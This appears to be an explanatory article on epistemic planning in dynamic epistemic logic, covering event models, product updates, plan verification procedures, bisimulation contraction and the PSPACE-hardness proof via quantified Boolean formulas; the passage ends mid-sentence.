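# Checking plans that depend on what other agents know or believe

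## What is a plan that depends on what others know?

Epistemic planning is a branch of automated planning, the part of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal. An ordinary planning problem is about physical facts, such as getting a parcel from the post office to a home. In an epistemic planning problem, the goal can also concern what somebody knows or believes. For example, a customer has to learn the new address, or a rival bidder must not find out the reserve price. Dynamic epistemic logic, a family of logics for how events change knowledge, gives such problems an exact form.

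*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) introduces the subject with an example. A father has ordered a birthday present for his daughter and needs it at home and wrapped by tomorrow. He can pick it up from the post office and wrap it at home, or wrap it at the post office and then go home. Either plan works if that is the whole goal. But he also wants his daughter not to know that he has the present, which Bolander writes as one extra clause in the goal, $\neg K_{\text{Daughter}}\,\text{Has}(\text{Father}, \text{Present})$. Bolander models wrapping as an action that everyone in the same place sees and nobody elsewhere notices. Wrapping the present at home therefore works only if the daughter is out; otherwise she would see him do it, so he has to wrap it at the post office.

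### Worlds, and what agents consider possible

To check whether that clause will hold, we need a description of the situation that includes the daughter's view of it. An epistemic state is such a description. It contains a set of possible worlds, each of which settles all the facts under discussion, and marks one of them as the actual world. For each agent, it also contains an accessibility relation, which links a world to the worlds that the agent considers possible there. These links can be pictured as arrows labeled with the agent's name.

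Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber, in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (2015), write this as a pair $(M, w)$. Here $M = (W, R, V)$, where

- $W$ is a non-empty set of worlds;
- $R$ assigns to each agent $a$ a relation $R_a \subseteq W \times W$, and $w R_a v$ means that at $w$ agent $a$ considers $v$ possible;
- $V$ assigns to each basic fact $p$ the set of worlds where $p$ is true.

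The $w$ in the pair is the actual world.

Their paper also contains a very small example with two agents, $a$ and $b$, and one fact $p$, for example that tomorrow's meeting is off. The meeting is off, but neither agent knows this. Two worlds are enough to model the situation, $w$, where $p$ is true, and $v$, where $p$ is false. The actual world is $w$. At either world, both agents consider both worlds possible. We call this state $s_0$.

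Statements about knowledge come from a simple grammar:

$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \wedge \varphi \mid K_a\varphi$$

Formulas combine basic facts using "not", "and" and "$a$ knows that". The formula $K_a\varphi$ is true at a world exactly when $\varphi$ is true at every world that $a$ considers possible there. In $s_0$, $K_a p$ and $K_b p$ are both false, because both agents consider $v$ possible and $p$ is false at $v$. But each agent knows that the other does not know $p$. For example, $K_a \neg K_b p$ is true because $K_b p$ is false at both worlds.

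Whether $K_a$ means "knows" or only "believes" depends on the arrows. In an S5 model, every accessibility relation is an equivalence relation, so it divides the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. The agent therefore always considers the actual world possible, and whatever it "knows" is true. This is the usual idealisation of knowledge, and $s_0$ fits it. Without the restriction, an agent can be wrong, and $K_a$ is better read as "believes".

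The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of "knows" or "believes" operators nested inside one another. A basic fact has depth 0, negation doesn't change the depth, a conjunction has the depth of its deeper part, and $K_a\varphi$ has depth one more than $\varphi$. So "Ann knows that Bob knows $p$" has depth 2, while "Ann knows $p$ and Bob knows $p$" has depth 1. Common knowledge of $p$ means that everyone knows $p$, everyone knows that everyone knows $p$, and so on without end, so it goes beyond any fixed depth. In terms of arrows, $p$ must hold at every world reachable by following any agents' arrows for any number of steps.

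The goal in the example is that both agents know $p$ while neither knows that the other does:

$$\varphi_g = K_a p \wedge K_b p \wedge \neg K_a K_b p \wedge \neg K_b K_a p$$

Its modal depth is 2. It's a more demanding version of the father's wish, because each agent has to learn something without finding out what the other knows.

### Actions that look different to different agents

Actions are harder to describe than situations, because two people can be present at the same event and come away with different ideas of what happened. Baltag, Moss and Solecki work through several such cases in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (1998). Their examples involve three children, two of whom have dirty faces. Each child sees the others' faces but not their own. In one scenario, the clean child falls asleep, and the other two tell each other that they don't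 know whether they are dirty. When she wakes, she doesn't consider it possible that they spoke. In another, she pretends to sleep and half hears a whisper, while the other two believe she is asleep.

Earlier logics, by Plaza and by Gerbrandy and Groeneveld, could handle announcements to everybody and announcements to groups isolated from all others, but not suspicion. Baltag, Moss and Solecki gave an action the same kind of structure as a state, with possible events in place of possible worlds. In 2022 they posted the intended journal version, *Logics for Epistemic Actions*, most of which they had written in 2004.

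An epistemic action, also called a pointed event model, consists of a finite set of possible events, one of which is marked as the event that really happens. Each event has a precondition, a formula that must be true for the event to happen. Each agent has a relation that links an event to the events the agent thinks may be happening when it occurs. The action is written $\alpha = (A, e)$ with $A = (E, Q, pre)$, where $E$ is the set of events, $Q_a$ is agent $a$'s relation on them, $pre$ gives the preconditions and $e$ is the actual event.

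Events may also have postconditions, which state how they change the facts. *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011) illustrates them with a version of the Sally–Ann test from developmental psychology. Sally leaves the room, and Ann may or may not move a marble from the basket to a box. The action has two events, both with the precondition that the marble is in the basket. One changes nothing, and the other has the postcondition that the marble is no longer in the basket. Ann can tell the two events apart but Sally can't, so afterwards Sally does not know where the marble is.

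In the running example nothing changes except what the agents believe, and the action of telling $a$ privately that $p$ has two events:

- $e$, with precondition $p$: $a$ hears that $p$. This is what really happens.
- $f$, with a precondition that is always true (written $\top$): nothing happens.

When $e$ happens, $a$ thinks that $e$ is happening and $b$ thinks that $f$ is. When $f$ happens, both agents think that $f$ is happening. This action is $\alpha_1$. Swapping the two agents' arrows gives the second available action, $\alpha_2$, in which $b$ is told privately.

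A public announcement of $p$ is simpler. It has a single event with precondition $p$, and everyone knows that it is happening. A semi-private announcement is between private and public. For example, $b$ sees $a$ open a letter that shows whether $p$ is true, but $b$ can't read it. This action has one event for each possible content, with preconditions $p$ and $\neg p$, and $a$ can tell them apart but $b$ can't. Terminology varies, and Bolander and Andersen call semi-private actions "privately observable". In these actions the other agents know that something has happened, whereas after $\alpha_1$ agent $b$ suspects nothing.

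### The product update

The product update, written $\otimes$, combines a state with an action. It pairs each world with each event that could happen there. From one pair, an agent considers another possible if it considers the second pair's world possible from the first pair's world, and likewise for their events. Facts carry over from the old world unless a postcondition changes them. Baltag and colleagues explain that this rule is based on the idea that an agent's uncertainty about the situation is independent of its uncertainty about the action, except that the action must be possible in the situation.

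Without postconditions, the new model $M \otimes A = (W', R', V')$ has these parts:

- $W' = \{(v, f) \in W \times E : (M, v) \models pre(f)\}$
- $(v, f)\,R'_a\,(u, g)$ exactly when $v R_a u$ and $f Q_a g$
- $V'(p) = \{(v, f) \in W' : v \in V(p)\}$

The symbol $\models$ means "makes true". The new actual world is $(w, e)$, the old actual world paired with the actual event. If the precondition of $e$ is false at $w$, that pair does not exist and the action is not applicable, meaning one can't carry it out in that state.

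We now apply $\alpha_1$ to $s_0$. Two worlds and two events give four pairs. We remove $(v, e)$ because $e$ requires $p$, which is false at $v$. The other three remain.

| World | Is $p$ true? | $a$ considers possible | $b$ considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(w, e)$, actual | yes | $(w, e)$ | $(w, f)$, $(v, f)$ |
| $(w, f)$ | yes | $(w, f)$, $(v, f)$ | $(w, f)$, $(v, f)$ |
| $(v, f)$ | no | $(w, f)$, $(v, f)$ | $(w, f)$, $(v, f)$ |

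In the top row, agent $a$ considers only $(w, e)$ possible. In $s_0$ agent $a$ considered both $w$ and $v$ possible, but $a$ knows that the event is $e$, and $(w, e)$ is the only surviving pair with $e$ in it. Agent $b$ also considered both worlds possible but thinks that the event is $f$, so $b$ considers $(w, f)$ and $(v, f)$ possible.

According to the table, at the actual world $a$ now considers only $(w, e)$ possible, where $p$ is true, so $a$ knows $p$. Agent $b$ considers $(v, f)$ possible, where $p$ is false, so $b$ does not know $p$. At both worlds that $b$ considers possible, $a$ considers $(v, f)$ possible and so does not know $p$. Agent $b$ therefore wrongly believes that $a$ doesn't know $p$. Agent $a$ knows all this about $b$.

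The two lower rows are a copy of $s_0$, with $f$ attached to the names of the worlds. The model must keep these old possibilities because agent $b$ noticed nothing and still considers them. Two worlds, $(w, e)$ and $(w, f)$, now agree on every fact, including that the meeting is off, and differ only in what $a$ knows. The actual world is no longer among those that $b$ considers possible, so this is no longer an S5 model, and from here on the right word for $b$ is "believes" rather than "knows".

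Of the goal's four clauses, $K_a p$ now holds, and so do both negative ones. Only $K_b p$ is missing, which is what $\alpha_2$ is for. (Whether $\alpha_2$ supplies it without disturbing the other three takes a second update to find out.)

It matters that the telling was private. In their slides on the same results, Bolander and colleagues add a public announcement of $p$ to the available actions. The announcement leaves a single world in which $p$ is common knowledge, so both agents know $p$ after one step and both negative clauses fail. In the semi-private version, $b$ watches $a$ open the letter, after which $b$ still does not know $p$ but does know that $a$ knows whether $p$. If somebody then tells $b$ that $p$, $b$ will also know that $a$ knows $p$, and the last clause of the goal will fail.

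### One designated world or several

So far the description has marked a single world as actual, which is the viewpoint of an outside observer who knows all the facts. A planner usually doesn't know them all, so Bolander and Andersen allow several designated worlds, which are the ones that may be actual as far as the planner can tell. A formula is true in such a state only if it is true at every designated world. An action may likewise have several designated events, and it is applicable only if, at every designated world, at least one of them can happen.

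In Bolander's example, the father does not know which of two local post offices has the parcel. Both worlds are designated, and an arrow for the father runs between them. His plan starts with going to the first office and trying to pick the parcel up. While he is planning at home, he cannot tell whether this will work, so both worlds stay designated. But he knows he will find out when he tries, so the arrow between them disappears. Bolander and Andersen call uncertainty that he has only while planning "plan-time" uncertainty, and uncertainty that would persist even while he carries out the plan "run-time" uncertainty. He can try both offices in turn, go home and wrap the parcel, a six-step plan that works in either case. If the parcel is at the first office, the trip to the second office is wasted, which a branching plan avoids.

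The running example assumes that the messenger who is to tell $a$ knows whether the meeting is off. If the messenger does not know, both $w$ and $v$ are designated. The event $e$ can't happen at $v$, so $\alpha_1$ is not applicable and the plan fails at its first step, even though $p$ is true. An all-knowing observer may therefore approve a plan that the person carrying it out cannot rely on.

### Checking a plan and finding one

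A planning task has three parts: an initial epistemic state $s_0$, a finite set $L$ of available epistemic actions, and a goal formula $\varphi_g$. A plan is a finite sequence of actions from $L$ that one can carry out in order from $s_0$ and after which $\varphi_g$ is true. It may use the same action many times, and it may be empty. To write this compactly, let $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$ mean "$\alpha$ is applicable, and $\varphi$ is true after it". Then $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_j$ is a plan exactly when

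$$s_0 \models \langle\alpha_1\rangle \cdots \langle\alpha_j\rangle \varphi_g$$

Bolander and colleagues define two decision problems, that is, problems with a yes-or-no answer, in these terms:

- **Plan verification:** given a finite $s_0$, a sequence $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_j$ and a goal $\varphi_g$, does the line above hold?
- **Plan existence:** given a planning task, is there any sequence of its actions for which it holds?

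"Checking a plan" always means the first of these, in which the sequence is part of the input. In plan existence, one looks for a sequence of any length.

Two groups combined planning with dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) at about the same time. Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel defined the DEL planning problem in *Planning based on dynamic epistemic logic* (2010), and Bolander and Andersen introduced the name "epistemic planning" the following year. In *DEL planning and some tractable cases* (2011), Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel describe Bolander and Andersen's results as independent of their own and the aims as different. They write that Bolander and Andersen wanted to know whether any algorithm can decide if a plan exists, while their own goal was to find special cases that are easy enough to use, with computer games in mind. Their example comes from the stealth game *Thief*, in which a thief may see a guard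 from behind while the guard believes that nothing has happened. This action has the same two-event structure as $\alpha_1$.

The difficulty of such a problem depends on how the work of solving it grows with the size of the input, which here is the description of the task. A short description can stand for a huge number of situations. If Bolander's father has $n$ parcels to bring home instead of one, there are at least $2^n$ possible situations, since each parcel is either at the post office or at home, but the length of the shortest plan grows only in proportion to $n$.

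Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by this kind of growth.

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. As a rough guide, these are the feasible ones.
- **NP** contains the problems where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding a timetable without clashes may be laborious, but anyone can quickly check a finished one.
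- **PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the input size, however long it takes.

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that the three classes differ, though most specialists expect that they do. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete for the class if it also belongs to it. An undecidable problem is in none of these classes, because no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly, however much time and memory it has.

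Unlike the timetable, which is difficult to find but quick to check, an epistemic plan can be difficult to check too. Bolander and colleagues proved that plan verification is PSPACE-hard, and Bolander and Andersen proved that plan existence with several agents is undecidable. Achilleos (2026) later showed in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* that plan existence remains undecidable even when no action changes any fact and no precondition has a modal depth above 1.

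## How is such a plan checked, step by step?

The direct way to check a plan is to carry it out on the model, one action at a time.

1. Test whether the precondition of the next action's actual event is true at the actual world. If it is false, stop, because nobody can carry out the plan as written.
2. Compute the product update and continue from the new state.
3. When no actions remain, evaluate the goal at the actual world of the last state.

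If there are several designated worlds, the plan has to pass at every one of them.

The preconditions have to be tested along the way, not all at the start, because one action can make another possible. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Aucher and Schwarzentruber, 2013) gives an example from the battle of Waterloo. Wellington sends Blücher a message that he wants to attack at dawn, and Blücher replies that he knows. The precondition of the reply is that Blücher believes Wellington wants to attack, which is false at the start and becomes true once the first message arrives.

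### Finishing the running example

After $\alpha_1$, the running example had three worlds, $(w,e)$, $(w,f)$ and $(v,f)$, and $K_b p$ was the only one of the goal's four clauses that did not yet hold. The second action, $\alpha_2$, is the same private announcement with the agents swapped. Its events are $e'$, in which $b$ hears that $p$, and $f'$, in which nothing happens.

The action is applicable because $p$ is true at the actual world $(w,e)$. Three worlds and two events give six pairs. Since $p$ is false at $v$, we remove $(v,f,e')$, which leaves five worlds.

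| World | Is $p$ true? | $a$ considers possible | $b$ considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(w,e,e')$, actual | yes | $(w,e,f')$ | $(w,f,e')$ |
| $(w,e,f')$ | yes | $(w,e,f')$ | $(w,f,f')$, $(v,f,f')$ |
| $(w,f,e')$ | yes | $(w,f,f')$, $(v,f,f')$ | $(w,f,e')$ |
| $(w,f,f')$ | yes | $(w,f,f')$, $(v,f,f')$ | $(w,f,f')$, $(v,f,f')$ |
| $(v,f,f')$ | no | $(w,f,f')$, $(v,f,f')$ | $(w,f,f')$, $(v,f,f')$ |

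For example, before $\alpha_2$, agent $a$ considered only $(w,e)$ possible, and $a$ thinks the new event is $f'$. So in the top row $a$ considers only $(w,e,f')$ possible.

The four clauses of the goal can now be read off the table, starting each time from the top row.

- $K_a p$ is true, because $a$ considers only $(w,e,f')$ possible and $p$ is true there.
- $K_b p$ is true, because $b$ considers only $(w,f,e')$ possible and $p$ is true there.
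- $\neg K_a K_b p$ is true. At $(w,e,f')$, the world that $a$ considers possible, $b$ considers $(v,f,f')$ possible, where $p$ is false.
- $\neg K_b K_a p$ is true for the mirror-image reason, by way of $(w,f,e')$ and then $(v,f,f')$.

So $\alpha_1, \alpha_2$ is a plan, as Bolander and colleagues state. Each agent has learned that the meeting is off and wrongly believes that the other has not. Telling $b$ first would work just as well, because actions that change no facts and have purely factual preconditions can be done in either order, unlike the two messages at Waterloo.

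### How the state grows, and how to shrink it

Evaluating a formula in a given state is cheap: it takes time polynomial in the size of the state and the formula. The trouble is the size of the state. If $s_0$ has $W$ worlds and each action has $m$ events, one update can produce $W \cdot m$ worlds, and $j$ updates can produce

$$W \cdot m^j.$$

Suppose $j$ agents, instead of two, each hear privately in turn that the meeting is off. World $w$ can occur with any combination of "told" and "nothing happened", which gives $2^j$ worlds. World $v$ can occur only with "nothing happened" throughout, which adds one. The total is 5 for two agents, as in the table, but 1,048,577 for twenty.

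Most of these worlds don't matter. The truth of a formula at the actual world depends only on the worlds that one can reach from it by following arrows, so the check can discard the rest. In the example, each agent believes that nobody else has heard anything. From the actual world, one step leads to one of $j$ worlds in which exactly one agent has been told. From there the arrows lead only to the two worlds in which nobody has. For $j \geq 2$ this makes

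$$1 + j + 2 = j + 3$$

reachable worlds. For two agents that is again 5, so there was nothing to discard in the table, but for twenty agents it is 23. If the check discards unreachable worlds after every update, it never has to hold more than 43 worlds at once, even for twenty agents.

The second remedy is to merge worlds that no formula can tell apart. The exact notion is a bisimulation, a relation between worlds that satisfies three conditions whenever it links $x$ to $y$:

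- the same basic facts are true at $x$ and $y$;
- for each agent, every world that the agent considers possible at $x$ is linked to some world that the agent considers possible at $y$;
- for each agent, every world that the agent considers possible at $y$ has, in the same way, a partner among those the agent considers possible at $x$.

Two worlds are bisimilar if some bisimulation links them. In a finite model, this happens exactly when the same formulas are true at both. Merging all bisimilar worlds gives the bisimulation contraction. *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions* (Bolander and Burigana, 2024) describes it as a smallest model bisimilar to the original.

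For example, suppose that $a$ hears privately that $p$, and then somebody announces $p$ to everyone. The announcement removes $(v,f)$ and leaves $(w,e)$ and $(w,f)$. Both are reachable, since $b$ considers $(w,f)$ possible at the actual world $(w,e)$. But $p$ is true at both, and nobody at either world thinks $p$ might be false. The two therefore merge into one world where $p$ is common knowledge, and it no longer matters that $a$ heard first.

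The model can also be contracted at the end of the father's plan from Bolander's introduction. When he is home with the wrapped present, the recorded facts are the same in both designated worlds, one for each post office, so one world is enough. Bolander calls contractions indispensable in practice because without them, sequences of updates tend to produce very large models.

Partition refinement (Paige and Tarjan, 1987) is a standard algorithm for finding the bisimilar worlds. It first groups worlds that have the same facts. It then splits a group whenever some agent considers a world in a certain group possible at one member but not at another, and it stops when no group needs splitting. In the five-world table, the four worlds where $p$ is true start out together. They differ in who considers $(v,f,f')$ possible: nobody at $(w,e,e')$, only $b$ at $(w,e,f')$, only $a$ at $(w,f,e')$, and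 both at $(w,f,f')$. One round of splitting separates all four, so no worlds can be merged and the state cannot be reduced below five worlds.

Merging is safe after every step, not just at the end, because bisimilar states remain bisimilar after a product update with the same action, provided that the action is applicable in both.

One can shrink the state further if only formulas up to some depth matter. A formula of modal depth 2 can't depend on worlds more than two steps from the actual world. But the preconditions of a plan's actions also use up depth. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) uses a result by Bolander and Lequen that if two states agree on all formulas up to depth $b$, they still agree up to depth $b - d$ after an action whose preconditions and postconditions have depth at most $d$. If the goal at Waterloo has depth 2, the initial state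 has to be right up to depth 3, because the reply's precondition has depth 1.

A model that only needs to be correct up to depth $k$ can sometimes be made smaller than the one produced by merging worlds that agree up to depth $k$. A world $d$ steps from the actual world only needs to be correct up to depth $k - d$, so another world can often replace it even if the two differ at greater depth. Bolander and Burigana use this to build contractions that can be exponentially smaller than the usual ones.

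Neither remedy helps when somebody is unsure about many separate events. Suppose that the messenger stops at the desks of $j$ colleagues in turn while $b$ watches from across the room. At each desk the messenger either tells the colleague that the meeting is off or says nothing about it, and $b$ can't hear which. No colleague notices the other stops. For all $b$ knows, any subset of the colleagues may have been told, so $b$ considers $2^j + 1$ worlds possible, including the one where the meeting is on. With thirty colleagues, that is more than a billion worlds. None can be discarded, because they are all one step from the actual world, and no two can be merged, because any two differ in who believes $p$ or in whether $p$ is true.

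### Checking without building the final state

Aucher and Schwarzentruber gave a procedure that needs little memory even in such cases. Each world in the final state is a world of $s_0$ followed by one event for each action. The procedure generates and tests these worlds one at a time, as it needs them to evaluate a formula, so it never stores the full list. In the version below, $\text{check}(w, e_1 \dots e_i, \varphi)$ returns whether $\varphi$ is true at the world $(w, e_1, \dots, e_i)$.

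```
check(w, e1 … ei, φ):

  if φ is a basic fact p:
      return whether p is true at w

  if φ is ¬ψ:
      return not check(w, e1 … ei, ψ)

  if φ is ψ1 ∧ ψ2:
      return check(w, e1 … ei, ψ1) and check(w, e1 … ei, ψ2)

  if φ is K_a ψ:
      for each world u that a considers possible at w:
          for each choice of events f1 … fi such that
                  a considers fk possible when ek happens:
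              if check(u, f1 … f(k-1), pre(fk)) is true for every k:
                  if check(u, f1 … fi, ψ) is false:
                      return false
      return true

  if φ is ⟨α⟩ψ, and e is the actual event of α:
      return check(w, e1 … ei, pre(e)) and check(w, e1 … ei e, ψ)
```

To check a whole plan, one calls the procedure on the actual world of $s_0$, an empty list of events, and the formula $\langle\alpha_1\rangle \cdots \langle\alpha_j\rangle \varphi_g$. The procedure's last case tests each precondition and adds each actual event to the list. Aucher and Schwarzentruber wrote this case for a weaker operator, "if $\alpha$ is applicable, then $\psi$ is true after it". A plan with an impossible step would pass with that operator, so checking plans requires $\langle\alpha\rangle$.

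The main case is $K_a\psi$. For example, to find out whether $K_a K_b p$ is true after $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, we call $\text{check}(w, e\,e', K_a K_b p)$.

1. At $w$, agent $a$ considers $w$ and $v$ possible. When $e$ happens $a$ thinks that it is $e$, and when $e'$ happens $a$ thinks that it is $f'$, so the only choice of events is $e\,f'$.
2. Try $w$ first. The preconditions of $e$ and $f'$ are true there, so the next call is $\text{check}(w, e\,f', K_b p)$.
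3. Agent $b$ also considers $w$ and $v$ possible, and thinks that the events are $f\,f'$. These can happen anywhere.
4. At $(w,f,f')$ the fact $p$ is true, so the loop continues. At $(v,f,f')$ it is false, so $K_b p$ is false at $(w,e,f')$.
5. Therefore $K_a K_b p$ is false at the actual world, and the goal's clause $\neg K_a K_b p$ is true.

The procedure never generated $(w,f,e')$, one of the five worlds in the table. At its deepest point, it held three worlds in memory, the actual one and the two on the path to the answer.

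The general argument about memory is similar. Let $n$ be the combined size of the initial model, the actions and the formula. Each call has a strictly smaller input than the call that made it, because either the formula is shorter or the call tests a precondition and omits that action and all later ones. So at most about $n$ calls are open at any time. Each open call stores only its current world, one event per action and its place in the loops. The total memory is polynomial in $n$, so the problem is in PSPACE, and so is plan verification, which is a special case.

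The procedure needs little memory but can take a long time. With thirty desks, each open call stores one world and at most thirty events, but if $K_b\psi$ is true, the procedure has to check all of the more than a billion possibilities before it can return "true". If a second onlooker $c$ is equally unsure, $K_b K_c \psi$ can require a billion tests for each of the first billion possibilities. The procedure also doesn't keep its results, so it may evaluate the same formula at the same world many times. For a plan whose state stays small, the direct method with contractions is usually the better choice, and planners typically contract after each update. The next section covers whether a better method could avoid the exponential time in general.

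Another approach would be to rewrite the formula so that it no longer mentions any actions. For example, "after $\alpha_1$, $b$ believes $p$" is true in exactly the states where $p$ is true and $b$ already believes it, because $b$ notices nothing. Every formula of this logic can be translated this way, but Aucher and Schwarzentruber point out that the result can be exponentially longer than the original. This approach therefore gives only an exponential bound on time and no polynomial bound on memory.

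Their procedure does not cover postconditions. It is simple to extend if a postcondition can only make a fact true or false. To look up $p$, the extended procedure goes back through the stored events to the last one that set $p$, and consults $w$ only if there is none. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2018) reports that the problem remains in PSPACE for a more general version of the logic that includes postconditions.

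### What a failed check shows

The simplest failure is a false precondition. The reviewer then knows which step is impossible and which formula would have to be true first.

If the goal requires somebody to know something and they don't, the check produces a chain of worlds. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ had to rely on each other, so that the goal included $K_a K_b p$. The check would then fail, and the trace above would be the chain. It leads from the actual world to $(w,e,f')$ by $a$'s arrow, and from there to $(v,f,f')$ by $b$'s, so $a$ thinks it possible that $b$ thinks it possible that the meeting is on. The events in the worlds' names also show the cause. At $a$'s step, $e'$ changes to $f'$, which means that $a$ did not notice $b$ being told. One repair is to let $a$ see $b$ being told.

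A secrecy clause, such as the goal that the daughter does not know about the present, fails when her father has the present in *every* world she considers possible. The evidence of failure is the whole list of those worlds rather than such a chain. When the clause passes, one world that she considers possible and in which he doesn't have the present is enough to prove it.

Chains can be longer, as in the Waterloo example. Aucher and Schwarzentruber show that after Blücher's reply reaches Wellington, Blücher still does not believe that Wellington believes that Blücher knows about the attack. The chain has three steps: Blücher thinks it possible that Wellington thinks it possible that Blücher thinks it possible that Wellington does not want to attack. Blücher believes that his reply never arrived, and that Wellington therefore still believes that the first message never arrived.

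The same example contains a trap for reviewers. One of the formulas that Aucher and Schwarzentruber list as true after the reply is that Wellington believes that Blücher knows. It is true, but only because Wellington no longer considers any world possible. In their model, when the first message arrives, Wellington believes that nothing has happened, so he considers only a world possible in which Blücher doesn't know. The reply cannot happen in that world, so the update removes it and leaves him with none. A formula $K_a\varphi$ is true whenever there is no world to refute it, so by the same rule Wellington also "believes" that he does not want to attack. (If the first event had left him unsure whether his message had arrived, the reply would have settled the question and the belief would be genuine.)

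A plan can leave an agent considering no world possible if it gives the agent a false belief and later contradicts it. This can't happen in an S5 model, where every agent considers the actual world possible. A reviewer can guard against it by adding to the goal, for each agent $a$, the clause $\neg K_a(p \wedge \neg p)$, which is true exactly when $a$ considers at least one world possible.

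## When is checking hard, and when is it easy?

A classical plan is easy to check. If every step is fully specified and nobody's knowledge matters, a state is just a list of facts, each true or false. The checker tests whether the first step's precondition holds, applies the step's changes, and goes on to the next step. The list stays the same length throughout, so with $m$ facts and $j$ steps, the checker goes through $m$ facts about $j$ times, which takes polynomial time.

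An epistemic state can grow with every update. The recursive procedure from the previous section doesn't store all the worlds, but it may have to visit them. Bolander and colleagues proved that plan verification is PSPACE-hard, so no procedure can check every plan in polynomial time unless P equals PSPACE.

### Turning a logic problem into a plan

Their proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas, which are statements about all or some truth values of their variables. An example is

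$$\forall p_1 \exists p_2\,(p_1 \leftrightarrow p_2),$$

The formula $\forall p_1 \exists p_2\,(p_1 \leftrightarrow p_2)$ means "for every value of $p_1$ there is an equal value of $p_2$". This is true, because $p_2$ can always take the same value as $p_1$. Swapping the quantifiers gives $\exists p_1 \forall p_2\,(p_1 \leftrightarrow p_2)$, which means "there is a value of $p_1$ that equals every value of $p_2$". This is false, because $p_2$ can be true or false, and no single value of $p_1$ equals both.

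Deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is PSPACE-complete. Suppose we can quickly translate any such formula into a state, a plan and a goal, so that the plan reaches the goal exactly when the formula is true. This translation, called a reduction, would turn any fast plan checker into a fast method for deciding these formulas, and therefore for solving every problem in PSPACE.

This reduction works because belief operators quantify over worlds. $K_a\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ holds at *all* worlds that $a$ considers possible, and its dual $\hat K_a\varphi$, short for $\neg K_a \neg\varphi$, is true if $\varphi$ holds at *some* such world. If the plan can create a world for every truth assignment and connect these worlds with the right arrows, nested belief operators in the goal can simulate the quantifiers $\forall$ and $\exists$.

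For a formula with $n$ variables, the construction needs only one agent, $a$:

- The initial state is a chain of worlds $w_0 \to w_1 \to \dots \to w_{2n+1}$, with $w_0$ as the actual world. At each world $a$ considers only the next one possible, and at the last world $a$ considers none possible.
- There is one action $\alpha_i$ for each variable $p_i$. Its events form a tree, and all their preconditions are always true. From the actual event, at depth 0, a single line of events runs down to depth $i-1$. There it splits into a "true" branch and a "false" branch, which both continue to depth $2n+1$. At depth $n$, a side chain of $i$ further events leaves the "true" branch.
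- The plan is $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$.

When we apply $\alpha_i$, everything from depth $i$ to the end of the chain splits into two copies, one for each value of $p_i$. After all $n$ actions, there is one world at depth 0, two at depth 1, four at depth 2, and so on up to $2^n$ at depth $n$. Each world at depth $n$ stands for one truth assignment.

The side chains record which variables are true. From a world at depth $n$, one can follow the main branches for $n+1$ more steps until $a$ considers no world possible. If the world lies on the "true" branch of $\alpha_i$, one can enter the side chain instead. That walk ends after exactly $i$ steps, because a world in the product needs an event from every action and $\alpha_i$ has run out of events. (A walk that enters several side chains at once ends with the shortest of them, so its length is still the number of a true variable.) On the "false"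 branch, there is no walk that ends after $i$ steps. We can therefore replace $p_i$ in the goal by

$$P_i = \underbrace{\hat K_a \cdots \hat K_a}_{i \text{ times}} K_a \bot.$$

The formula $\bot$ is always false, so $K_a\bot$ is true exactly where $a$ considers no world possible. Replacing each $\forall$ with $K_a$ and each $\exists$ with $\hat K_a$ completes the goal.

### The two formulas as plans

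For $n = 2$, the initial state has six worlds, $w_0$ to $w_5$, and each of the two actions has twelve events. After both actions, agent $a$ considers two worlds possible at the actual world, which we call T and F after the value of $p_1$. At T, $a$ considers TT and TF possible, and at F, $a$ considers FT and FF possible. The second letter is the value of $p_2$.

| World at depth 2 | Lengths of the walks that end | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | $P_1 \leftrightarrow P_2$ |
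|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT | 1, 2, 3 | true | true | true |
| TF | 1, 3 | true | false | false |
| FT | 2, 3 | false | true | false |
| FF | 3 | false | false | true |

The formula $\forall p_1 \exists p_2\,(p_1 \leftrightarrow p_2)$ becomes the goal $K_a \hat K_a (P_1 \leftrightarrow P_2)$. This goal requires that, from both T and F, agent $a$ considers possible some world where $P_1$ and $P_2$ agree. Agent $a$ considers TT possible from T and FF possible from F, so the plan reaches the goal.

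Swapping the two operators gives the goal $\hat K_a K_a (P_1 \leftrightarrow P_2)$. This goal requires a single world, T or F, from which $P_1$ and $P_2$ agree at every world that $a$ considers possible. T fails because of TF, and F fails because of FT, so the same two actions from the same initial state do not reach this goal.

The argument is the same for more variables. A world at depth $i$ fixes the values of $p_1$ to $p_i$, and the next operator in the goal ranges over the two worlds that also fix the value of $p_{i+1}$.

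The input stays small, with $2n+2$ worlds and $n$ actions of $4n+4$ events each. For thirty variables that means 62 worlds and thirty actions of 124 events, but the final state has more than a billion worlds at depth 30 alone. Contraction doesn't help, because all these worlds are reachable and no two are bisimilar, since any two differ in some $P_i$. The construction also uses no physical facts for actions to change or depend on, so the difficulty comes entirely from what the agent considers possible.

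Bolander and colleagues designed the construction for plan existence, where the goal has extra clauses that force a plan to use every action. Verification does not need these clauses, because the input already contains the sequence of actions.

### How the result came about

In 2013, Aucher and Schwarzentruber had already proved that evaluating formulas of dynamic epistemic logic is PSPACE-hard. They called this surprising, because without actions the same problem is in P. Their proof also represents a true variable by a chain of a certain length, but it handles the quantifiers differently, using an operator in their language for a choice between two actions. For each variable, one action adds the right chain and the other changes nothing. If the variable is quantified with $\forall$, the rest of the formula has to be true after both actions. If it is quantified with $\exists$, the rest has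 to be true after at least one.

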